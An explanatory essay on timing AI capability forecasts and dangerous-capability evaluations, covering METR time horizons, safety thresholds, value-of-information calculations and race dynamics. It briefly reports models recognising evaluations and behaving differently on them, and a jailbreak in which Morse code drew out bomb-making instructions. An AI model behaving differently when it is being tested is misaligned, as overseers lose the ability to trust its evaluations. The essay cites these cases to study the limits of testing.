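# When to forecast and test AI capabilities while the trend is uncertain

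## Forecasts, evaluations and why the effort has to be rationed

Capability forecasting and capability evaluation are the two main ways to find out what AI models can do and will soon be able to do. A forecast estimates abilities that models do not have yet, ideally with a date and probabilities. An evaluation tests what a model can do now. Much of this work focuses on abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, or carrying out AI research without people. Companies and governments use both forecasts and evaluations when deciding how heavily to guard a model.

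Good forecasts and evaluations take skilled people and a lot of time. Nobody can test every model for everything or rework a forecast whenever a company releases something new, so forecasters and testers have to choose when to do the work. This choice is difficult mostly because they don't know how quickly models will improve over the months they are planning for.

### One forecast and one test

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the coming year, including one about AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tracks time horizons and tests leading AI models independently of the companies that build them. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. As Cotra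 explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. The recent pace might have been faster, though the data were ambiguous, so Cotra set the median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Because the forecast gave a date and a range for a quantity that would be measured anyway, the public could check whether it was wrong.

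Measuring that quantity is laborious. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the work starts with people: METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Staff then connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it, and adjust the set-up on a small practice set. After that they launch six independent runs of every task in a larger set, around a thousand runs in all, and check them for cheating. Finally they fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

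1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half.

A model's time horizon, which people often misread, refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish much faster, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

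In February METR estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the figure literally. The model's results on METR's 19 software engineering tasks of over eight hours were more telling, since it had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. There were also reports of AI agents writing a web browser and a C compiler. Seven weeks after making the forecast, with ten months left, Cotra dropped it and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

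So a test result can quickly overturn a forecast. Testers also depend on forecasts, because a test only distinguishes between strong models if some of them fail it, and hard tests take months to build. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within a month Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. As Lee pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR needs tasks beyond a model's ability in order to bracket that ability. Without enough of them, nobody could tell whether the jump was a real acceleration or noise. By May METR was warning that its suite was unreliable above 16 hours. Anyone who took a 100-hour forecast seriously in early 2025 would have had reason to start building week-long tasks then.

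### Thresholds, elicitation and effective compute

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger precautions. Nine of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such thresholds. Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR quoted, set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy required safeguards to be ready before release for models at its High level, and during development for models at its Critical level. If a test comes after a model has crossed one of these thresholds, the safeguards will probably be late too.

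Whether a test shows the crossing depends partly on elicitation, which means getting a model to display its full ability through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. The set-up affects results even on ordinary software tasks. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, it ran several models on the same tasks under both. OpenAI's o3 had an estimated horizon of 94 minutes under the old framework and 78 minutes under the new one, while GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes and 6.0 minutes. The difference in task scores was statistically significant for both models, and METR suspects that the old scaffold drew out slightly stronger performance.

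Dangerous abilities are also hard to test because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like inability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes companies keeping versions of their models with fewer restrictions for testing. It also recommends allowing for techniques that outsiders discover later, since an ability that nobody can draw out on release day may become accessible within months.

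Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upward for improvements in algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model with three times the computing power of its predecessor, using algorithms that are twice as efficient. The new model then has six times the effective compute. This gives testers a rough idea of how much a model's abilities may have changed before testing begins. The Frontier Model Forum calls the algorithmic part "compute multipliers" and lists them among the things developers consider when they try to identify training runs that may bring a jump in ability. But effective compute is only loosely related to any particular dangerous skill, so a company cannot tell from the size of a training run whether a model has crossed a threshold.

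### Who does the work and what they run short of

Developers test their own models. They have the earliest access and the most computing power, and they also have products to release. Governments run institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR and Apollo Research work outside both companies and governments, and METR now runs its tests on Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK institute built. In forecasting, the research group Epoch AI tracks empirical trends in AI, and Metaculus runs a platform where many people forecast the same questions.

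Forecasters use expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. None of these methods has much of a track record yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks forecasts that have come due and could show whose probabilities to trust. They also describe how far estimates can swing, as when the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between a 2022 survey of AI researchers and its successor a year later. A planner who had treated the earlier date as settled would have had to redo the plan.

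The shortage of expert time is easiest to see at METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes an organisation of 30 people, funded mainly by philanthropy, that accepts free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies. A staff that size cannot time human experts on every long task. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the others. Each measurement takes a skilled professional at least a working day, and failed attempts don't count towards the average. The human times are therefore least reliable for the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

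Computing power also limits the work, because testers repeat each task several times and longer tasks generally need longer runs. Access to models is another limit. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It was assessing two large questions: whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR called its evaluation preliminary. A single time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it could have used up the whole access period. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models for which it had no time horizon, and gave limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps.

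New tests are perhaps the hardest thing to produce quickly. METR's January 2026 time-horizon suite came ten months after the original, and staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected or re-timed 53. The tasks they dropped or changed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on, or wrongly scored, and testers often discover such faults only after running models on them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. METR's suite began to measure the top models less reliably within weeks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

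AI models would help a great deal if they could write the tests themselves. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. However, the staff rated the newest models as borderline at this work, whereas models a year earlier had clearly fallen short. The shortage of test designers may therefore ease, but a team planning for next year can't count on it.

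### Four evaluations in two years

Suppose that a team can run four thorough evaluations over the next two years. It is worried about one capability threshold, which it places five doublings of the time horizon above today's best model, so a model at the threshold could finish tasks 32 times as long. The team's estimate of when models will get there depends on which trend it believes. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days if the fit goes back to 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress could also stall. The table shows the month in which each schedule would reveal the crossing, assuming smooth growth and tests that always detect a crossing that has happened.

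| Pace of progress | Models cross the threshold | Tests in months 6, 12, 18 and 24 | Tests in months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Tests in months 15, 18, 21 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | month 32 | nothing to find yet | nothing to find yet | nothing to find yet |
| Doubling every 131 days | month 21.5 | month 24 | missed | month 24 |
| Doubling every 89 days | month 14.6 | month 18 | missed | month 15 |
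| Stall | never | nothing to find | nothing to find | nothing to find |

The late schedule looks best in the table, but it leaves the team without any measurement for more than a year. If progress is fast, the first result arrives after the crossing, and the team has no warning to prepare safeguards. If the team tests early, it would know the pace well by month 12, and at the fastest rate it would have watched models cover about four of the five doublings. But it would have no evaluation left to confirm the last one and would have to rely on a forecast, which might be good enough if the trend held. Spacing the evaluations evenly avoids the worst of both problems but is still three months late in the fast case. Choosing each date after seeing the previous result is probably wiser than fixing all four now, but the team still has to choose the first date before it has any results.

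The team has to decide what to measure as well as when. A time horizon on software tasks may be a poor guide to how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. A measurement that takes less effort and changes earlier, such as a benchmark score partway through training, could be more useful to the team than one of its four evaluations.

Developers also have to decide how thorough each evaluation should be. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that take very different amounts of time and resources. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe, and finish within days. When a model is near a threshold, testing for a particular skill that experts regard as an obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack, for example by giving novices a long series of laboratory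 steps with and without the model's help, takes so many resources that developers may not be able to do it for every model. A team could replace two of its thorough evaluations with a larger number of quick comparisons. It would then test more often, but a quick test with poor elicitation can return a low score for a model that has the ability, and a team that believes such a score may be worse off than one that never ran the test.

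## How to calculate what a forecast or a test is worth

A team choosing between a quick test, a thorough one and no test needs to know how much either test is likely to improve the outcome of its decision. This expected improvement is called the value of information. To calculate it, the team takes the expected loss from acting on its present beliefs and subtracts the expected loss from acting after getting the test or forecast result. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

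Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the mathematics for decisions such as whether a factory should accept a batch of parts. Write *L*(*a*, *s*) for the loss from taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *s*. The value of perfect information is

min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − E[min over *a* of *L*(*a*, *s*)]

where E means the average over all the possible states. In the first term the decision maker picks one action and lives with it whatever the state turns out to be. In the second, the decision maker learns the state and then picks. A real test only gives a result *r*, which shifts the probabilities without settling the matter, so its value is

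min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − E[min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *s*) given *r*]]

The inner average uses the probabilities updated on the test result, and the outer average covers all possible results. Subtracting the cost of the test from its value gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the net gain. If the decision maker would take the same action after every possible result, the two terms are equal and the test has no value for that decision.

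Perfect information usually can't be bought, but its value is easy to calculate and shows the most that a real study could be worth. In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal any unknown quantity. No study of that quantity can be worth more than a sensible person would pay the clairvoyant to reveal it.

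### Safeguards that cost 10 and a disaster that costs 100

Suppose a company is about to release a model that may have a dangerous ability. Safeguards cost 10 units, and they always work. If the model is dangerous and the company releases it without safeguards, the loss is 100 units. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. The Australian weather research organisation CAWCR uses it to work out what a forecast is worth to someone who can pay for protection before a storm.

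If the model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, releasing it unguarded has an expected loss of 100*p*, and guarding it has a loss of 10 whether or not it is dangerous. The company should therefore guard the model when *p* is above 10% and release it unguarded when *p* is below 10%. At exactly 10%, the two choices are equally good. With perfect information, the company would guard the model only when it was dangerous, so the expected loss would be 10*p*.

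| Chance of danger | Best choice now | Expected loss now | Expected loss with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | release unguarded | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | either | 10 | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 9 |
| 20% | guard | 10 | 0.20 × 10 = 2 | 8 |
| 90% | guard | 10 | 0.90 × 10 = 9 | 1 |

Below 10%, the information helps by catching the rare dangerous model. Each catch saves 90, the cost of the disaster minus the cost of safeguards, so the information is worth 90*p*. Above 10%, the company would use safeguards anyway, and the information helps by sparing it unnecessary ones, which is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). The value is highest at 10%, where the two lines meet and the company is indifferent between using safeguards and not. At 50%, where the company is most uncertain whether the model is dangerous, perfect information is worth only 5,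 because safeguards are already clearly the right choice.

### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose the company now has an imperfect test. It has an 80% chance of detecting an ability the model has (its sensitivity) and a 90% chance of clearing a model without the ability (its specificity). The company puts the chance of danger at 10%.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 80 of them and miss 20. The other 900 would be safe, and the test would clear 810 and wrongly flag 90. So 170 models would test positive, and 80 of those (47%) would be dangerous. The remaining 830 would test negative, and 20 of those (2.4%) would be dangerous.

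After a positive result, releasing unguarded would have an expected loss of 47, so the company guards and pays 10. After a negative result the expected loss of releasing is 2.4, so the company releases. Its average loss per model is

0.17 × 10 + 0.83 × 2.41 = 1.7 + 2.0 = 3.7

The test lowers the expected expense from 10 to 3.7, so it is worth 6.3, or 70% of the value of perfect information. That percentage is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.8 − 0.1). CAWCR notes that this holds whenever the chance of the event equals the ratio of cost to loss.

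The test loses value faster than perfect information does as the company's starting belief moves away from that point. It is worth 3.6 at a starting belief of 20% and only 0.46 at 2%. At 90% it is worth nothing, because two thirds of the models with a negative result would still be dangerous and the company would guard them all anyway. The test can change the decision only if the starting belief is between about 1.4% and 33%.

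Those figures assume that the company ignores a result when it ought to. The general formula in *Predictability and economic value*, also from weather forecasting, assumes instead that the user follows every forecast. With *o* for the chance of the event, *α* for cost divided by loss, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the share of the value of perfect information that the user gains is

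[min(*α*, *o*) − *F α* (1 − *o*) + *H o* (1 − *α*) − *o*] / [min(*α*, *o*) − *α o*]

This gives 0.7 again at a 10% chance of danger, but minus 15.3 at 90%. At 90%, a company that dropped its safeguards after every negative result would lose 15.3 units more on average than one that never tested.

Weak elicitation makes a test less valuable by lowering its sensitivity. If a quick test with weak elicitation finds only half of the dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, it is worth 3.6 at a 10% chance of danger. That may still be good value. If the quick test costs 0.2 and the thorough one costs 2, their net gains are 3.4 and 4.3. But at a 20% chance of danger, the quick test is worthless, because a negative result only lowers the chance to 12% and the company still has to guard. The thorough test's net gain is then 1.6.

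Real tests probably often resemble the weaker one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and gives the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are also increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them. Both problems lower a test's sensitivity by an amount that nobody can measure well, and a company that enters 80% in the formula when the true sensitivity is 50% will trust its negative results too much.

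### What a forecast adds

A forecast can be valuable even though it doesn't reveal whether a particular model is dangerous. Suppose the company's 10% is an average over two trends it considers equally likely. If progress is fast, the next model has an 18% chance of being dangerous, and if progress is slow, the chance is 2%. If a forecaster could tell the company which trend holds, the company would guard in the fast case, at a cost of 10, and release in the slow case, with an expected loss of 2. The average is 6, compared with 10 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 4.

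Now suppose the company is going to run the 80% test anyway. In both the fast and slow cases, it would guard after a positive result and release after a negative one. Its expected loss is therefore 3.7 with or without the forecast, so the forecast is worthless. The forecast regains a little value if the test is expensive. If the test costs 1, it is worth running in the fast case but not in the slow one, where it reduces the expected loss by only 0.46. Knowing the trend lets the company skip the test in the slow case, which saves 0.27 on average.

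The value of a forecast and the value of a test can't simply be added together, because two pieces of information are sometimes worth more as a pair. In Howard's 1966 paper, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing the costs is worth 1/96 of a unit of profit and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, which add up to 28/96. Knowing both is worth 29/96, because the company can then avoid every contract on which it would lose money.

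In the same example, the value of knowing a quantity was not proportional to its uncertainty. The rivals' lowest bid could lie anywhere between 0 and 2 and the company's costs anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bid was only twice as uncertain, yet knowing it was worth 27 times as much. Howard and Matheson's reprint explains that the company could use knowledge of the rival bid to control whether it won the contract, whereas knowing its own costs only kept it out of bad deals. A forecasting team that works on whatever it feels least sure about may therefore be working on a question whose answer is worth much less than another's.

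### Why the date matters

In the safeguard example, a team with one thorough test left should not use it while it puts the chance of danger at 2%, if it expects that estimate to reach 10% within the year and can still act then. The test would be worth 0.46 now and 6.3 later. Waiting until the estimate has passed 33% would also waste the test, because by then no result could persuade the company to drop its safeguards. In the meantime, the team needs a rough estimate of the chance of danger, which a forecast or a cheap benchmark can supply.

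The decision must also still be open. If the company has already published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), a test result comes too late to change that release. The result might still help the company decide what to do with its next model, so a team that wants to justify a late test should calculate the test's value for that later decision.

Between those cases lie results that arrive late but not uselessly so. Suppose the company releases the model unguarded and gets the test result after a fraction *f* of the harm has happened. Assume that the harm builds up evenly and that late safeguards still cost 10. The expected loss is

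- 10 × *f* for harm that happens before the result,
- 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 for safeguards after a positive result, and
- 0.02 × 100 × (1 − *f*) for later harm from dangerous models that the test misses.

These add up to 3.7 + 8*f*, so the test is worth 6.3 − 8*f*. If a third of the harm comes first, the value falls to about 3.6. Once *f* exceeds 79%, the company would do better to use safeguards from the start and skip the test. Safeguards that take months to build reduce the test's value further, because harm continues after the result until they are ready, so even a test in the month of release may be too late.

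### The value of knowing AI timelines

Funders face a larger version of the same problem when they decide how quickly to spend money on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled the best spending schedule and tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

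How fast to spend depends heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simple model in which the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade if the timeline is about ten years. With a median of 100 years, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50.

Two months after the joint paper, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the model to estimate what better timelines would be worth. The post compares a short-timelines view, with a median arrival date of 2027, and a medium view, with a median of 2039, then the Metaculus community forecast. Cook found the best schedule for each view, then calculated how a funder would fare by following it if the other view were right. Each schedule is scored by the probability of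 success, discounted for time. The model has two versions, one for money and one for the capacity of the whole community, which the community can use to build more capacity or to reduce risk directly.

| Version | The funder moves from near-certainty in | Score with the old schedule | Score with the new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | medium to short timelines | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
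| Money | short to medium timelines | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | medium to short timelines | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | short to medium timelines | 0.148 | 0.217 | about 45% |

The post's opening summary reverses the directions, giving 40% for the move to short timelines and 20% for the move to medium ones. This looks like a slip, because the detailed results agree with Cook's conclusion that people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. They spend early and give up years of growth.

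In the model, moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the views changes the best schedule very little, and a shift of less than ten percentage points brings almost no gain.

The large percentages measure the gain after the funder has changed its mind, assuming the new view is right. Before the research, a funder who is 95% sure of short timelines sees only a 5% chance of learning otherwise. Using the figures for money, perfect information would raise that funder's expected score by at most 0.05 × (0.172 − 0.127), or about 0.002, which is roughly 1% of the total. For a funder starting from even odds, it could add at most about 10%. So the funder who could gain most from being corrected is also likely to see the least reason to pay for the research.

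Cook warned that the parameters were personal guesses and that a more robust version of the model would probably give smaller gains in the same direction. Cook was also less confident in these results than in the earlier ones about spending. Cook thought that funders were spending too little even for medium timelines, so pushing for more spending made sense whichever view was right. The gain from moving to short timelines is therefore probably larger than the model shows, because extra money achieves more when other funders are spending too little. An appendix covers the working time that people lose by deliberating, using a toy model that Cook called highly flawed.

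The dates are now outdated, with 2027 only weeks away. But the method requires only two views of the future, the best plan for each, and the score of each plan if the other view turns out to be correct. An AI company could use it today with one view that puts a threshold six months away and another that puts it two years away.

### When the losses are guesses

The calculation assumes that a disaster would cost ten times as much as the safeguards, but nobody knows the exact ratio, and the test's value is sensitive to it. If the chance of danger stays at 10%, the 80% test is worth 6.3 when the disaster costs 100, but only 2.3 when it costs 50. If the disaster costs 1,000, the test is worth nothing. Even after a negative result, a 2.4% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 24, so the company still has to spend 10 on safeguards. If the worst outcomes would be far costlier than any safeguard,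 a moderately good test can never clear a model.

Raiffa and Schlaifer argued that people who refuse to put numbers on such things still make decisions, usually by falling back on conventions such as treating 0.05 and 0.95 as magic numbers. Raiffa and Schlaifer also showed how to avoid pricing everything directly. In their example, a clinic director who has to compare a new drug's cure rate with its side effects can ask how much better the cure rate would have to be before the clinic adopted the drug. Similarly, an AI company can ask at what probability of danger it would start paying for safeguards. If the answer is 10%, the company can infer a cost-to-loss ratio of one to ten without putting a price on a disaster.

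People can also disagree about how bad a disaster would be and still agree that the test is useful. With a 10% chance of danger, the test can change the decision for any disaster with a loss between about 21 and 415. Someone who puts the loss at 50 and someone who puts it at 300 should both want the test, though they will disagree about how much to pay for it.

I would add one reservation about extreme losses, which the mathematics does not remove.

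The method treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, and Raiffa and Schlaifer require this proportion to hold over the whole range of outcomes. This is a fair assumption for a company that can average over many moderate risks. For a disaster that would end the company or kill many people, the unit has to measure how bad the outcome is rather than what it costs in money.

### When people ignore the result

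*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the practical value of dangerous-capability tests depends on whether the findings inform deployment, and warns that other priorities may override accurate results. In the example, if the company acts on a fraction *q* of positive results and releases the model unguarded after the rest, the test is worth 6.3*q* at a 10% chance of danger.

If the chance of danger is 20%, the test can increase the expected loss. Without it, the company would have guarded every model at a cost of 10. With it, the expected loss is 20 − 13.6*q*, which exceeds 10 if *q*, the share of alarms the company acts on, is below about 74%. This happens because the company drops safeguards after a negative result and doesn't reliably use them after a positive one. But a company that ignores that many alarms might not have guarded its models without the test either, in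 which case the test would still be an improvement.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, studied the problem for weather warnings. In their version of the fable, running to help costs the villagers $60 and losing three sheep costs $600, the same ratio of one to ten. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his cries are false. But real villagers stop coming after too many false alarms. If people's willingness to respond rises in step with the warning threshold, protection is cheap, and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings.

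They advise including the users' real behaviour in the calculation, and warning less often if false alarms are wearing people out. They admit that the exact relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. For AI tests, a higher alarm threshold would also let more of the dangerous models through, so a company would probably do better to commit in advance to what it will do after each result. The team can then check whether the company kept its commitment the last time and use that record to estimate *q*.

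### When rivals are deciding too

A single decision maker who is free to ignore a result can't expect to lose by receiving it at no cost. When there are several decision makers, such a result can leave the one who receives it worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms making the same product. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can see the other's choice before making its own, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is 3, and the follower earns only 9. The follower loses because the leader knows its choice will be seen and makes more units as a result.

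AI developers may be in a similar position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries to superintelligence. It suggests that certainty about the capability needed might encourage a confident frontrunner to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. News of being behind can be just as harmful. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies responding to rivals' breakthroughs with quick releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short.

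The calculation should include the harm from such a reaction. If publishing a result adds 6.3 percentage points to the chance of a separate disaster with a loss of 100, that cancels the whole value of the 80% test. A developer can reduce this harm by choosing who receives the result. For example, it can tell a regulator that a model needs safeguards without telling rivals how strong the model is. METR publishes its time horizons, so every developer can see who is ahead. But if a result stays secret, outsiders can't check it and other companies can't use it to prepare for the same danger.

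Rivals also limit how much harm a developer can prevent by acting on its own results. Suppose half of the harm would happen anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer's safeguards can then prevent a loss of only 50, and the test is worth 2.3 to it instead of 6.3. If four fifths of the harm would happen anyway, the test is worth nothing to the developer, because even after a positive result the safeguards would cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of only 9.4. A government that could require safeguards from every developer might still have good reason to pay for the test.

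## Why some years may reveal more about AI progress than others

The value of a test or a forecast depends on how much the result might change someone's beliefs. For AI progress, that probably varies a lot from year to year. Forecasters should learn more from a year in which developers train models with ten times more computing power than ever before than from a year of small refinements. Someone with a fixed budget for forecasting may want to save some of it for the most informative years, if it's possible to predict which those will be.

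### Measuring how informative a period is

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most remote work by 2031. If they expected next year's evidence to raise that to 70% on average, they should already say 70%. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

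The size of the movement can be predictable even when its direction is not. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. The observer starts with a belief of 25%. After one toss the belief will be either 50% or 0%, so the observer knows it will move by 25 percentage points but not in which direction. The second toss will move it by 50 points if the first coin landed heads and not at all if it landed tails.

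The law of total variance puts this in a formula. Let *X* be the unknown quantity, for example 1 if both coins land heads and 0 otherwise. Then

Var(*X*) − E[Var(*X* given the new evidence)] = Var(E[*X* given the new evidence])

The left side is the expected fall in uncertainty, and the right side is the variance of the future estimate. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 3/16 before the coin tosses. The first toss removes 1/16 on average and the second removes the remaining 2/16, so the second toss is twice as informative as the first.

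An informative period is one in which uncertainty is expected to fall more than usual for a period of that length. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) call the variance of the next period's beliefs "suspense" and use it to study how mystery novels and game shows should time their revelations. This measure doesn't account for how the beliefs will be used. A year could settle the date of AGI and still have no value to a company that would install the same safeguards whatever the date.

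*What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if an event is going to happen, good evidence will on average push a 60% forecast up towards 100%. This is consistent with the rule about direction, because only someone who already knows the outcome could use this fact to predict which way the forecast will move. Suppose a clue turns up 80% of the time if the event is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. The 60% forecast will rise to 74% on average if the event is coming and fall to 39% if it isn't. A forecaster who gives these two cases probabilities of 60% and 40% will therefore expect an average forecast of 60%, the same as the current one.

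Swings in published forecasts are a poor measure of how informative a period was. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the predictions moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Some of the excitement after a striking AI release may be a similar overreaction.

### Why growth may run out around 2030

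*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, argues that the next few years will be unusually informative. It starts from the inputs to AI progress. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Higher spending contributes a factor of 2.5, faster chips 1.3, and chips better suited to AI another 1.3, which multiply to 4.2. Researchers have also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Four times three gives a twelvefold annual increase in effective compute.

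If that continued until about 2028, a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same multiple that separated GPT-4 from GPT-2. But the inputs can't keep growing at this pace much longer:

- **Money.** Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's computing power in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would take trillions.
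- **Chips.** AI chips already fill around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading ones. After one more doubling, their numbers could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, which might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029.
- **Power.** AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%.
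- **Researchers.** Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs a growing workforce. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and the supply of talented people will run short at some point, probably in the early 2030s.

The chip limit matters most in the calculation. With 20% more chips a year and each chip 30% better, computing power would grow by 56% a year instead of tripling or quadrupling. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. A rough check gives the same range. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases 144-fold in two years. If algorithms still improve threefold a year but computing power grows by only 56%, the same increase takes 3.2 years. It takes about five if algorithms improve only 1.7-fold a year because researchers have less computing power for experiments.

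The article concludes that by about 2028 to 2032, either AI will earn enough money and do enough of the research to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow. It gives very rough probabilities of 40% for AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for a later arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else, with the caveat that these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. The split between sustained and slowing progress is the useful part for a forecaster. The two futures look much alike in 2026, because compute is growing quickly in both, but they should look quite different by 2032.

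### What four quiet years would show

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval if it has not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the fast world, AI that can do most remote work has a 30% chance of arriving each year. In the slow world, today's methods lack something important and the chance is 3%.

The probability of four years without an arrival is 0.7⁴ = 24% in the fast world and 0.97⁴ = 89% in the slow one. The forecaster's credence in the fast world should therefore fall from 50% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.89), or about 21%. The table's last column applies the variance formula to the question of which world is real, where the uncertainty starts at 0.25.

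| Years without an arrival | Credence in the fast world | Chance of arrival in the next year | Expected fall in uncertainty over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% | 0.033 |
| 1 | 42% | 14.3% | 0.035 |
| 2 | 34% | 12.2% | 0.034 |
| 3 | 27% | 10.4% | 0.031 |
| 4 | 21% | 8.8% | 0.026 |
| 10 | 4% | 4.0% | 0.002 |

The chance of arrival in the next year almost halves over four years, even though neither world has changed, because the forecaster has learned that the slow world is more likely.

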